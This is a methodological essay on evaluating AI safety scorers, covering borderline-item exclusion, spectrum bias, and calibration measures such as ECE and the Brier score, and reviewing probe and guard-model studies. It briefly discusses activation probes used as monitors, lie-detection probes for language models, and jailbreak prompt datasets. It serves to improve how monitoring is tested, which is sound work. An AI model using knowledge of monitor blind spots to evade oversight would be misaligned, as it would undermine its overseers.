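Excluding borderline items leaves AUC unchanged if, within each class, they have the same distribution of scores as the clear items. All three AUCs are then equal, as they would be if the researcher deleted items at random from each class. Borderline items are unlikely to meet this condition, because a scorer that responds to harm at all will tend to give a moderately harmful reply a middling score, closer to those of the other class. Exclusion also leaves AUC unchanged for a scorer that ranks every pair correctly,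 such as A.

### Correlation rises even when accuracy is the same everywhere

Pearson's r increases after exclusion for a different reason, which applies even if the scorer is no worse in the middle of the scale than at the ends. Suppose the labels are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each score is a linear function of the label plus a random error of constant size. The researcher deletes a band of width w around 0.5. The average squared distance of the labels from the centre was 1/12 and is now (1 + w + w²)/12, so their variance has grown by a factor of

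k = 1 + w + w².

The variance of the errors is the same as before. The old correlation r therefore becomes

r′ = r√k / √(1 + r²(k − 1)).

Deleting the labels from 0.3 to 0.7 gives w = 0.4 and k = 1.56. A correlation of 0.60 rises to 0.68, one of 0.30 to 0.37, and one of 0.90 to 0.93, even though the scores' scatter around the line relating them to the labels is unchanged. In the ten-item dataset, dropping the two borderline items raises B's r from 0.71 to 0.83 but barely changes its Spearman's rho, which goes from 0.515 to 0.524.

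Psychologists use this effect on purpose in extreme-groups designs, where they measure many people on a cheap test and invite only the highest and lowest scorers for an expensive one. De Haas (2018), in *How to Enhance the Power to Detect Brain–Behavior Correlations With Limited Resources*, simulated a study that gives 180 people a behavioural test and scans the brains of the 15 highest and 15 lowest scorers. This design had a better than 85% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. A study that scanned people at random would need about 100 scans for the same chance. Starting from a study of 30 random people, he estimated that reaching this chance would cost an extra €1,200 with screening or €22,680 with more scans.

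Dropping the middle of the population inflates the correlation. Under the simulation's assumptions, keeping only the top and bottom twelfth multiplies the variance by about 3.5, so the formula for r′ gives about 0.51 when the true correlation is 0.30. De Haas accepts this and recommends the design for testing whether a relation exists, but calls it unsuitable for estimating how strong the relation is. A true correlation of 0 stays at 0 on average, so the design does not produce extra false discoveries.

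He also concedes that extreme groups can hide a curved relation. The same applies to safety scorers. One scorer might give 0.95 to every reply labelled from 0.3 to 0.7, while another scores those replies correctly. If the two agree on the clear replies, a test that leaves out the middle of the scale cannot distinguish them. Developers usually need to know how strongly a scorer's output is related to harm, not just whether it is related, and an extreme-groups design measures that strength badly.

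### The high-stakes probe study

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) removed the middle of the scale from both its training and test data. Its probes use the activations of the language model Llama-3.3-70B to flag "high-stakes" conversations, whose text suggests that significant harm could follow. For example, a complaint about dangerous negligence on a building site is high-stakes, while an argument about where to have dinner is low-stakes.

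They prepared the test data as follows:

1. GPT-4o rated each conversation from 1 (extremely low stakes) to 10 (extremely high stakes), and separately rated its own confidence from 1 to 10.
2. The researchers deleted conversations with a stakes rating from 4 to 7, and those with a confidence below 8. One appendix gives the confidence limit as 6 instead.
3. Conversations rated 1 to 3 became the low-stakes class, and those rated 8 to 10 became the high-stakes class.
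4. The researchers then balanced the classes, so that half of every test set was high-stakes.

McKenzie and colleagues trained the probes on about 8,000 texts written by GPT-4o and tested them on 6,461 items from six outside datasets, which include medical reports, social media posts and prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. The main probe had a mean AUC of 0.916 across the six datasets. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes items, and the best LLM used as a monitor caught 55%. They conclude that neither the probes nor most of the LLMs could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They see the probes as a first filter that passes suspicious conversations on for further checks, and in that role a false positive rate of 20% to 40% could be acceptable.

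The paper does not give the number of items removed as ambiguous. The researchers drew roughly 1,000 to 4,000 items from each source, but they also removed items to balance the classes, so readers cannot calculate the ambiguous share from the final sizes. That share strongly affects the full AUC. Suppose, as in the invented example, that the probe's AUC is 0.80 on clear–borderline pairs and 0.55 on borderline–borderline pairs. If ambiguous items made up 10% of each class, an AUC of 0.916 on the clear items would correspond to a full AUC of 0.89. If they made up 40%, it would correspond to 0.80.

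McKenzie and colleagues also checked GPT-4o's labels against their own judgement. They rated 20 items from each dataset on a scale of 1 to 10, with two people rating each item, and converted the ratings to high or low stakes using a cutoff of 5.

| Dataset | Two people agree | Person and GPT-4o agree |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF (chatbot conversations) | 80% | 89% |
| Mental Health (social media posts) | 85% | 92% |
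| Aya Redteaming (harmful prompts) | 58% | 75% |
| Average of all six datasets | 78% | 87% |

Two people still disagreed on more than a fifth of the items, although GPT-4o had been confident about all of them. The filter therefore removed conversations that one model was not confident about, which are not the same as those people disagree on. The samples are small, and the margin of error for agreement between two people on Aya Redteaming is ±21 points.

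The researchers report that the probes did worse on conceptually ambiguous datasets, where human agreement was lower. The probes' AUCs of 0.95 on Anthropic HH-RLHF and 0.90 on Aya Redteaming fit this pattern. The Mental Health results do not, because people agreed on most of that dataset's items, yet the probes did worse than nearly all the LLM monitors. Many false alarms there came from very short posts without context, such as "What's the schedule?"

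### From the filtered test to live traffic

The results support the claim that probes trained on synthetic text can separate very high from very low stakes in mostly real text, using about a millionth of the compute of an LLM monitor. The comparison between probes and LLMs is also fair in that all were tested on the same items, although their ranking could change if the borderline items were included.

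The results cannot show how many alarms an operator would get, because a false positive rate of 1% on clearly low-stakes items is a poor guide to the rate on conversations that GPT-4o would have rated 4 to 7. Suppose a service has 10,000 conversations a day, of which 100 are clearly high-stakes and 2,000 are borderline. McKenzie and colleagues measured the first two rates in the table, but the 10% rate for borderline conversations is an assumption.

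| Conversations | Number | Share flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly high-stakes | 100 | 43% | 43 |
| Clearly low-stakes | 7,900 | 1% | 79 |
| Borderline | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |

An operator who relied on the filtered test would expect 122 alarms but get 322, most of them for a type of conversation the test left out. Some of the 200 extra alarms might be useful, but nobody can tell from the test sets, which contain no conversations rated from 4 to 7. The training data contain none either, so the probes had no such examples to learn from.

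If 20% of the conversations that count as safe are borderline, and the scorer flags 10% of the borderline ones and 1% of the clearly safe ones, the real false positive rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. The operator could raise the decision threshold to reduce alarms, but would then catch fewer than 43% of the high-stakes conversations.

Balancing the classes causes a separate problem for the paper's two-stage system, which sends the conversations with probe scores nearest the median to an LLM. In a balanced test set, the median lies near the boundary between the classes, where the probe is least certain. But if only one conversation in a hundred is high-stakes, the median lies among ordinary low-stakes conversations. McKenzie and colleagues say they would not recommend this selection rule for a deployed system.

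Other safety researchers also leave out uncertain items. *SafeAtlas-VL* excludes images on which its two GPT raters disagreed, so a scorer's results on the remaining images are weak evidence of how well it handles images that such models rate differently.

### What medical researchers have measured

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades as spectrum bias, which means that a test's measured accuracy depends on how mild or severe the cases in the study are. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, explain that it arises when researchers recruit patients and healthy controls separately. The patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and the controls the "healthiest of the healthy", much like the items rated 8 to 10 and 1 to 3 in the probe study.

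Pavlou and colleagues cite a review of 184 studies in which this design inflated the diagnostic odds ratio threefold. This ratio is the odds of a positive test among sick people divided by the odds among healthy people. A threefold inflation would make a test that is right for about 84% of each group appear right for about 90%. In another example, doctors used ultrasound to look for blood clots in the leg. A study that enrolled every eligible patient in turn found that the scans detected 70% of clots, while studies that did not enrol patients this way reported 100%. Pavlou and colleagues say the higher figure could be due to leaving out complex patients or ambiguous results.

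The effect is not universal:

- *Accuracy of Presepsin in Sepsis Diagnosis* reports an AUC of 0.90 for a blood test in six trials with healthy people among the controls, and 0.85 in four trials without them. Its authors did not test the difference for significance.
- *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* found an AUC of 0.96 in eight studies with healthy controls and 0.97 in four studies whose controls had other diseases.
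- *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* left out four studies with separately recruited controls and found no material change in overall performance.

These comparisons are between studies that also differ in equipment and patients, which could hide a real effect. They are still a reason not to apply a fixed correction to every result from clear cases. A test for a bacterium's genetic material may work equally well in mildly and gravely ill patients, and the pair formula gives no change for such a test.

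Research on heart scans isolates the effect of exclusion better, because it compares different ways of analysing data from the same patients. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* (Ma, Suri and Chu, 2014) combined 26 studies of CT scans for narrowed coronary arteries in which some scans were unreadable. Sensitivity is the true positive rate, and specificity is 1 minus the false positive rate.

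| Treatment of unreadable scans | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 98.0% | 87.4% | 0.99 |
| Counted as positive | 98.1% | 75.9% | 0.98 |
| Counted as negative | 91.7% | 89.0% | 0.96 |
| Counted as errors | 91.7% | 76.2% | 0.93 |

In the last row, an unreadable scan counts as a missed case if the patient was ill and as a false alarm if not. Some researchers prefer this approach, called "intention to diagnose", because it cannot overstate accuracy.

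Dropping unreadable results can distort the metrics more when they make up a larger share of the data. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography*, 78 of 285 blood vessels were unreadable. Including them lowered the scans' accuracy from 87% to 66% and the share of positive results that were correct from 56% to 27%. The share of negative results that were correct stayed at 95%, which suggests that the researchers counted unreadable vessels as positive, as a doctor does in effect by sending every such patient for another examination.

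Ma and colleagues nevertheless defend excluding unreadable scans if the chance that a scan is unreadable depends only on whether the patient is ill, and not on what the scan would have shown. Exclusion then leaves sensitivity, specificity and AUC unbiased. They simulated a test with a true sensitivity of 70% and a true specificity of 90%, with 10% of results missing at random. Exclusion recovered both values almost exactly, while counting the missing results as errors gave about 61% and 79%. The AUC of 0.93 in the table is therefore pessimistic and may not be correct.

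Their condition is that, within each class, the deleted items must resemble the kept ones in their scores. Exclusion leaves the pair formula unchanged under the same condition. Contaminated blood samples meet it, but borderline safety labels usually do not, because the features that make people hesitate over a text probably also make it hard for a scorer.

The probe study also deleted items for a different reason, their reference labels. An unreadable scan is a failure of the test under study, so its closest equivalent in safety is a guard model that answers "needs caution". Medical researchers sometimes exclude cases for both reasons. *Diagnostic Performance of the MeMed BV Test*, on a blood test that distinguishes bacterial from viral infections, left out patients with an equivocal test result and patients whose true diagnosis the experts could not settle. Two of the studies it covers had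 removed 116 and 98 indeterminate results before enrolling patients. As a result, neither the patients who are hard for the test nor those who are hard for the experts count against the test.

### The case for exclusion

The best argument for dropping borderline items is that a scorer should not lose marks for disagreeing with a label that may be wrong. Sun, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-based Nonparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve Analysis*, show that researchers who treat an imperfect reference as the truth underestimate AUC, provided that the errors in the labels have no relation to the scores once the true class is known. Let π₁ be the share of items labelled unsafe that really are unsafe, and π₀ the share of items labelled safe that really are safe. Their model implies that

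measured AUC − 0.5 = (π₀ + π₁ − 1) × (true AUC − 0.5).

This can explain a large drop. Suppose that labels are always right on clear items and right 60% of the time on borderline items. A perfect scorer ranks every truly unsafe item above every truly safe one, and orders items of the same true class at random. On pairs of borderline items, the formula gives it a measured AUC of 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.60. On pairs with one clear and one borderline item, its measured AUC is 0.80, because 40% of these pairs contain two items of the same true class, and its random order matches the labels in half of those. If 20% of each class is borderline, its measured AUC over all items is 0.92.

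The invented scorer with an AUC of 0.98 on clear items had an AUC of 0.905 on the full set, only slightly below this. Nearly the whole drop from 0.98 could therefore be due to bad labels, in which case reporting 0.905 would count the raters' mistakes against the scorer.

Researchers can also have a scientific reason to test only clear cases. If the question is whether a model represents a concept at all, unclear examples only add noise. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of probes for detecting lies by language models, separates this question from practical use. It uses AUC to measure how far a model's internal states distinguish truthful from deceptive answers. It notes that a deployed lie detector would need a strict limit on false positives, and leaves that to future work.

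### Why the case is weaker for a deployed scorer

An operator cannot drop borderline texts from live traffic, because identifying them requires reference labels, and the operator uses a scorer because new texts have no such labels. A test that leaves out these texts, a fifth of the total, therefore does not measure how the scorer would perform in live use, unless the operator has another way to recognise them and send them to a person.

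The argument from noisy labels also applies only to some borderline items. It applies to the joke and the coke reply, but not to the lock reply. The lock reply's label of 0.5 is accurate and becomes unreliable only when someone forces it into one of two classes.

Even noisy labels rarely need to be deleted when comparing scorers. In the formula from the model of Sun and colleagues, noise shrinks the distance between each scorer's expected AUC and 0.5 by the same factor, so the better scorer still has the higher expected AUC. Using more items or more raters per item can compensate for the smaller gap between scorers.

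The formula fails if the scorer's mistakes tend to match those in the labels. Pavlou and colleagues note that an imperfect reference can then make a test look better than it is. This could well happen when one LLM writes the labels and another, trained on similar text, is the scorer. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of "high-stakes" instead of a broader one. Deleting the items GPT-4o was unsure about does not address this, because the scorer can also share mistakes that GPT-4o made confidently.

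Clear cases do not always isolate a concept either, because extreme examples often contain words that give them away. A classifier that only counted words correctly classified 88.9% of the probe study's training data, helped by words such as "crisis" and "emergency" in high-stakes texts and "minor" and "delightful" in low-stakes ones. The researchers removed the texts with the most misleading words, and their probe did far better than word statistics on the outside datasets, so it had learned more than vocabulary. But the probe still flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and stopped flagging it when they removed the word "emergency". Moderately serious texts contain fewer such words, so they would better test whether a probe has learned the concept.

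### What to report when leaving items out

Exclusion does little harm if readers can see its effect. This takes a few extra numbers, which the researcher already has.

Before seeing any scores, the researcher should fix in writing the range of labels to exclude. Pavlou and colleagues warn that choosing a test's threshold after seeing the results overstates its performance, especially in small studies. Choosing the excluded range afterwards risks the same error. Someone who can widen it from 0.45–0.55 to 0.3–0.7 will usually find a width at which the AUC looks good. The written rule should also be unambiguous, unlike the two confidence limits in the probe study.

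The share of items removed should be reported separately for each class and dataset, since the pair formula needs both classes' shares. *Diagnostic accuracy of delirium diagnosis in pediatric intensive care* calls the share that remains the "index test yield" and pairs it with "effectiveness", the number of correct results divided by all the tests done. If 20% of items are excluded and a scorer is right on 95% of the rest, its effectiveness is 76%, which is a lower limit on its accuracy over the full set.

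**Results with and without the borderline items.** *Prospective Evaluation of Three Rapid Diagnostic Tests for Diagnosis of Human Leptospirosis* calculates accuracy with indeterminate results counted as negative, counted as positive, and left out. A safety researcher can do the same with borderline labels. As a further check, they can compute Spearman's rho or CPA over all the graded labels, which requires no cutoff.

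The share of removed borderline items that score above the decision threshold predicts how many extra alarms an operator will get. This measured share can replace the 10% assumed in the traffic example. The full distribution of the removed items' scores is more informative still. With the label cut at 0.5, B's AUC is perfect with or without items 5 and 6, so reporting both values would not reveal a problem. But B gives these two almost equally harmful replies scores of 0.05 and 0.95, ranking one as the safest in the set and the other as the most dangerous. C makes the only ranking error at this cut, but its scores of 0.55 and 0.45 place both replies near the borderline.

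## What each measure shows about calibration

An operator who reads a score of 0.7 as a 70% chance of harm relies on the scorer's calibration. For yes-or-no labels, this means that every score s the scorer gives must satisfy:

P(unsafe | score = s) = s.

Few texts in a test set have exactly the same score, so researchers group texts with similar scores into bins. A reliability diagram plots each bin's mean score on the horizontal axis and its share of unsafe texts on the vertical axis. A calibrated scorer's points lie on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean the scores are too high.

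### Expected calibration error and its bins

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from that diagonal, weighted by the number of texts in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) |o_b − s_b|.

Here n_b is the number of texts in bin b, o_b is the share of them that are unsafe, and s_b is their mean score. Some researchers square the gaps instead, as *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) notes, which gives large gaps more weight.

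The choice of bins can change the ranking of scorers. The table shows the ECE of the three example scorers on the ten items, with the label cut at 0.5 and equal-width bins.

| Scorer | One bin | Two bins | Ten bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| B | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| C | 0 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

With one bin, ECE is the absolute value of the signed bias, so B and C look perfectly calibrated. With two bins, C's five low scores average 0.19 and one of those five items is unsafe, so the average score differs from the unsafe fraction by only 0.01. With ten bins, most of C's scores share a bin with at most one other, so ECE mainly measures how far each score is from 0 or 1, and B has a slightly better ECE than C.

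Small bins also inflate ECE through chance. If a perfectly calibrated scorer gives ten texts a score of 0.5, the unsafe share will differ from 0.5 by 0.12 on average. With 1,000 such texts, the average gap is 0.013. Equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of texts, avoid nearly empty bins, but some inflation remains.

Studies of guard models usually bin texts by the model's confidence in its verdict, which is s for "unsafe" and 1 − s for "safe", and compare confidence with accuracy in each bin. This can hide a constant error in the scores. Suppose a scorer gives 0.8 to one group of texts, of which 90% are unsafe, and 0.2 to an equally large group, of which 30% are unsafe. Both scores are 0.1 too low. The scorer's confidence is 80% in both groups, so they fall in the same bin, where its accuracy averages 80% (90% for the first group and 70% for the second). ECE is therefore 0 when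 computed from confidence and 0.1 when computed from the scores.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score, the mean squared error against yes-or-no labels, needs no bins. It does mix calibration with the ability to tell texts apart, but a researcher can separate the two when many texts share each score. Let n_k texts have the score s_k, let o_k be the share of them that are unsafe, and let π be the share of all n texts that are unsafe. Then

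Brier = Σ (n_k/n)(s_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k/n)(o_k − π)² + π(1 − π).

The derivation has two steps:

1. Within one group, the mean squared error is the squared error of the group's average plus the variance of the labels, (s_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k).
2. The weighted average of the o_k is π, so the weighted average of o_k(1 − o_k) equals π(1 − π) minus the weighted average of (o_k − π)².

The term with s_k − o_k is called reliability, although a high value means poor calibration. Resolution, the term with o_k − π, is high when the scorer sorts texts into groups with very different shares of harmful texts. Uncertainty, π(1 − π), depends only on the test set. If a bin contains different scores, the decomposition is only approximate.

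Suppose half of all texts are unsafe. A calibrated scorer gives 0.8 to half the texts, of which 80% are unsafe, and 0.2 to the rest, of which 20% are unsafe. The table compares this scorer with a version that cubes every score and with a scorer that always gives 0.5. Uncertainty is 0.25 in each row.

| Scores | AUC | Spearman's rho | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
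| 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Cubed: 0.512 or 0.008 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.50 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Cubing the scores keeps their order, so AUC and rho stay the same, but it makes calibration much worse. An operator who wants to block texts with at least a 70% chance of harm would block half the texts using the original scores and none using the cubed ones. The constant score is perfectly calibrated because it equals the base rate, but it can't help the operator choose what to block because every text gets the same score.

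The cubed scores are much worse calibrated than the constant, but they also have a lower Brier score, because their resolution lowers it by more than their poorer calibration raises it. A lower Brier score is therefore not evidence of better calibration unless the researcher reports the calibration and resolution terms separately.

### The measures compared

| Measure | What it shows about calibration |
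|---|---|
| AUC, Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau | Nothing, since they depend only on order |
| Pearson's r | Almost nothing, since an offset or a change of scale leaves it unchanged |
| Accuracy, F1 | Only whether scores are on the correct side of one threshold |
| Signed bias | Whether the scores are right on average, with opposite errors cancelling |
| MAE | Mixes calibration with other errors, and can improve as calibration gets worse |
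| Squared error, Brier score | Mixes calibration with resolution unless the researcher splits it |
| ECE | Measures calibration directly, subject to the bins, but not the ability to tell texts apart |

A high Pearson's r does not imply good calibration. Scorer A's r with the graded labels is 1, but it has the highest ECE of the three scorers at every number of bins in the earlier table. A scorer with worse calibration can also have a lower MAE, because predicting the median minimises expected absolute error, and the median of a yes-or-no label is 0 or 1.

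### What a graded score can be calibrated to

When labels are graded, a score can estimate the chance that the label is above the cutoff, the share of raters who call the text unsafe, or the average severity. Suppose ten raters judge each of 100 replies. For every reply, six raters call it unsafe and give it a severity of 0.5, and four call it safe and give it a severity of 0.

- With a label cut at half the votes, all 100 replies are unsafe, so the calibrated score is 1.
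- The share of raters who call each reply unsafe is 0.6.
- The average severity is 0.3.

A scorer calibrated to one of these targets is off by at least 0.3 on the other two. The targets match only in special cases, such as when the raters are unanimous and every unsafe text has the maximum severity. A developer who reports "good calibration" should therefore name the target.

*Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (Leznik, 2026) adapts ECE to graded labels by replacing the share of unsafe texts in each bin with their mean label. With yes-or-no labels, the result is ordinary ECE. On the ten items with ten bins, this graded version is 0.25 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.02 for C. C therefore looks much better calibrated than B against the graded labels, although its ECE against the cut labels was slightly higher than B's.

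Even a scorer that matched all ten graded labels exactly would have an ECE of 0.19 against the binary labels cut from them. More data would not remove this kind of error. In a simulation by Leznik, a scorer that gave the correct probability for every item still had an ECE of 0.115 as the sample grew from 500 to 10,000, because the reference labels were made by thresholding those probabilities.

Leznik also claims that ECE penalises a correct score of 0.51 by about half a point even when the outcomes are random draws with that probability. This is wrong because ECE compares averages over a bin. If 51% of the texts scored 0.51 turn out unsafe, the bin's error is 0. The error becomes 0.49 if someone turns every 0.51 into a definite "unsafe".

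### Majority labels when raters disagree

A majority vote reduces the raters' vote shares to a single label. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that expected calibration error (ECE) against majority labels is therefore the wrong test where people legitimately disagree. They imagine an oracle that outputs the exact share of raters who chose each answer. Its top answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%. Its confidence is below 100% whenever the raters disagree, and ECE counts the difference as miscalibration.

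The test used ChaosNLI, where 100 people per item judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The items were chosen from existing datasets because earlier raters had disagreed about them. On one part of the data, the oracle had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary language model trained for the task.

As an alternative, Baan and colleagues measure the distance between the model's probabilities and the raters' shares on each item. For a yes-or-no question, this distance is |s − vote share|, so its average is the MAE against vote shares. It needs no bins and shows which items the model gets wrong. A small distance requires more than calibration, since a constant score equal to the average vote share is calibrated but far from the share on most items. The measure also needs many votes per item, because with only one vote each it would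 reward scores of 0 and 1, as MAE does against binary labels.

The argument is convincing if the score is meant to represent how people's judgements divide. It is weaker for an operator whose policy is to block whatever most of a panel would block. That operator needs the probability that a majority would vote to block, and a score of 0.6 understates that probability when the panel is known to vote six to four for blocking.

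The choice of target also matters when recalibrating a scorer. The usual method is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by a number T. A T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. Neither changes the order of the scores or the verdicts at a threshold of 0.5. Researchers choose T using separate labelled data, so the scores move towards whatever those labels represent. In Baan and colleagues' experiments, temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03 but reduced its mean distance from the raters' shares only from 0.26 to 0.22. The model made fewer very large errors, but it also matched the raters almost exactly on fewer items.

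In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) measure ECE against labels drawn at random from the raters' votes instead of majority labels, and average the result over 100 draws. A score of 0.6 is then correct for a text on which raters split six to four. In an artificial dataset where raters split 70 to 30 on one group of items, temperature scaling fitted to majority labels lowered ECE against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised ECE against the drawn labels from 6.26% to 9.64%.

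The same repair helped on real data, but not enough. The table shows Tao and colleagues' results for a large version of RoBERTa on ChaosNLI, measured against the drawn labels.

| Correction | ECE |
|---|---|
| None | 27.8% |
| Temperature fitted to majority labels | 10.6% |
| Temperature fitted to all the votes | 3.2% |
| Temperature fitted to one random vote per item | 2.8% |

The last row shows that a safety team with a small budget can fit one temperature without collecting 100 votes per text. A single random vote is often wrong for a particular text, but these errors average out across texts. Majority labels always favour the larger side, so their errors don't average out. The result comes from about 1,500 fitting items, and a team with far fewer would get a noisier temperature.

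Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, compared the two ways of fitting T for nine combinations of small models and datasets. Fitting to majority labels gave a worse Brier score against the raters' shares in all nine. This is unsurprising, because the other temperature was fitted to minimise that score on similar items. The size of the gap, which is more informative, was 0.002 to 0.003 for photographs of everyday objects, on which people mostly agree, and 0.045 to 0.134 for the contested sentence pairs.

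In five of the six language results, fitting to the raters' shares improved both the Brier score and ECE against majority labels. In the sixth, for DistilBERT on one half of ChaosNLI, it improved the Brier score from 0.184 to 0.140 but raised ECE from 0.091 to 0.130. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) reports that training on soft labels from only three to five annotators also helped slightly. None of this work on temperature used graded harm ratings, so the size of the effect for safety scorers remains an open question.

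### How exclusion hides overconfidence

Dropping borderline items from the test set can make a badly overconfident scorer look well calibrated. Suppose a test set has 800 clear items and 200 borderline ones, with half of each group safe and half unsafe. A confident scorer gives every item 0.99 or 0.01. It is right on all the clear items but only half of the borderline ones, and it misclassifies equal numbers of safe and unsafe items. A cautious scorer differs only in giving every borderline item 0.5.

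| Scorer | Items | ECE | AUC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 800 clear | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.0001 |
| Confident | all 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.098 |
| Cautious | 800 clear | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.0001 |
| Cautious | all 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.98 | 0.050 |

Across all 1,000 items, 90% of those the confident scorer rates 0.99 are unsafe, which gives the gap of 0.09. The two scorers differ only on the borderline items. McKenzie and colleagues removed such items from their tests, so their results cannot show how well calibrated the high-stakes probes are on them.

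Recalibrating on the clear items would make the problem worse, because the confident scorer is never wrong on them and the best T would push its scores closer to 0 and 1. On all 1,000 items, a T of about 2.1 would turn 0.99 into 0.90 and 0.01 into 0.10, which would bring ECE down to 0. But the scorer would still be miscalibrated on both kinds of item, with an ECE of 0.10 on the clear ones and 0.40 on the borderline ones. Among high-scoring items, the clear ones are unsafe more often than their scores imply and the borderline ones less often, so the errors cancel when the two are pooled. A researcher who keeps the borderline items should therefore also report ECE for them separately.

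### The 2024 study of guard models

Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (October 2024). The models included three generations of Llama Guard, two versions of Aegis, WildGuard and MD-Judge. The researchers rescaled each model's probabilities for its two possible verdicts on each text to add up to 1, then computed the confidence version of ECE with 15 bins.

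The best average ECE was 14.4% for prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% for replies, from MD-Judge. The worst was about 28% for both tasks. Several models, including Llama Guard and WildGuard, gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. According to the appendix, Aegis and MD-Judge did not show this pattern of overconfidence.

Some of these averages reflect the test sets as much as the models, because two of the seven prompt datasets contain only harmful prompts. On HarmBench, one of the two, the first Llama Guard had an ECE of 68.1%, mostly because it confidently passed prompts it should have flagged. Even a scorer calibrated on ordinary traffic would appear miscalibrated there, since every score below 1 would be too low.

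The study also warns that guard models are unreliable on jailbreak prompts. On one set of these prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. Overconfidence cannot explain all of that ECE, because it can add no more than the share of wrong verdicts, which is at most 13% at that F1. If the two figures are comparable, much of the ECE must come from verdicts that were right more often than WildGuard's confidence implied.

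ECE also varied with the model that wrote the replies. For WildGuard, it ranged from 9.2% on Qwen's replies to 37.3% on Koala's. These groups had only about 60 replies each, spread over up to 15 bins, so chance inflates the values and probably some of the differences.

Liu and colleagues then tried three corrections. They fitted temperature scaling on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and applied it to the other datasets. Contextual calibration uses the model's output for an input with no content, such as a single space, and adjusts all scores so that this input gets 0.5. Batch calibration uses the average output over many unlabelled texts instead. These last two methods shift the log-odds of all scores by a constant, which preserves their order but can change the verdicts.

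| Model and task, mean ECE | None | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% | 29.1% |
| WildGuard, prompts | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 21.3% |
| Llama Guard, replies | 22.7% | 19.4% | 19.1% | 20.5% |
| MD-Judge, replies | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% | 14.6% |

Contextual calibration was the best correction on prompts for four of six models, but it worsened calibration on replies for seven of nine. Temperature scaling lowered the average ECE on replies for eight of the nine, usually by less than four points. The effect was modest partly because of the data used to fit the temperature. On WildGuard's prompt test, a temperature fitted on XSTest lowered Llama Guard's ECE from 28.6% to 26.0%, while one fitted on 100 texts of the same kind as the test lowered it to 19.9%.

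### Safety-Flag, 2026

More recent evidence comes from Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, a manuscript dated 25 July 2026. It puts general-purpose LLMs and guard models through the same test, with about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks:

- BeaverTails has replies that may be harmful in any of 14 ways.
- XSTest pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones that look similar.
- Ethics describes everyday actions that are moral or immoral.
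- WildGuard includes prompts written to get past safety training.
- Aegis is the dataset with the "needs caution" label.
- ToxiChat has offensive and inoffensive dialogue.
- ToxiGen has statements about social groups, many of them toxic without any slur.

About half the items from each are harmful. Every general-purpose model chose whether to flag each item and gave a confidence score from 1 to 10. Hu also recorded the probability of the chosen option, fitted one temperature per model on half of the items, and tested it on the other half. The table gives results for the six general-purpose models. The last column is the error rate on the half of the items with the highest confidence. These errors would remain if people reviewed only the less confident half.

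| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE | ECE after scaling | Errors in confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.126 | 0.038 | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 | 0.037 | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 | 0.051 | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 | 0.035 | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 | 0.048 | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 0.118 | 33.2% |

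All six models were overconfident, with an average confidence of 94% and an average accuracy of 74%. OLMo had almost the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), but it missed more than half of the harmful items, and its most confident verdicts were wrong a quarter of the time. A developer who chose by ECE alone would prefer OLMo to Gemma, which made far fewer mistakes.

Temperature scaling reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdict, so Llama still flagged 85% of the harmless items. ECE fell much more than in the earlier study by Liu and colleagues, probably in part because Hu fitted and tested each temperature on items from the same benchmarks. An operator with a new kind of traffic would probably see results closer to those of Liu and colleagues.

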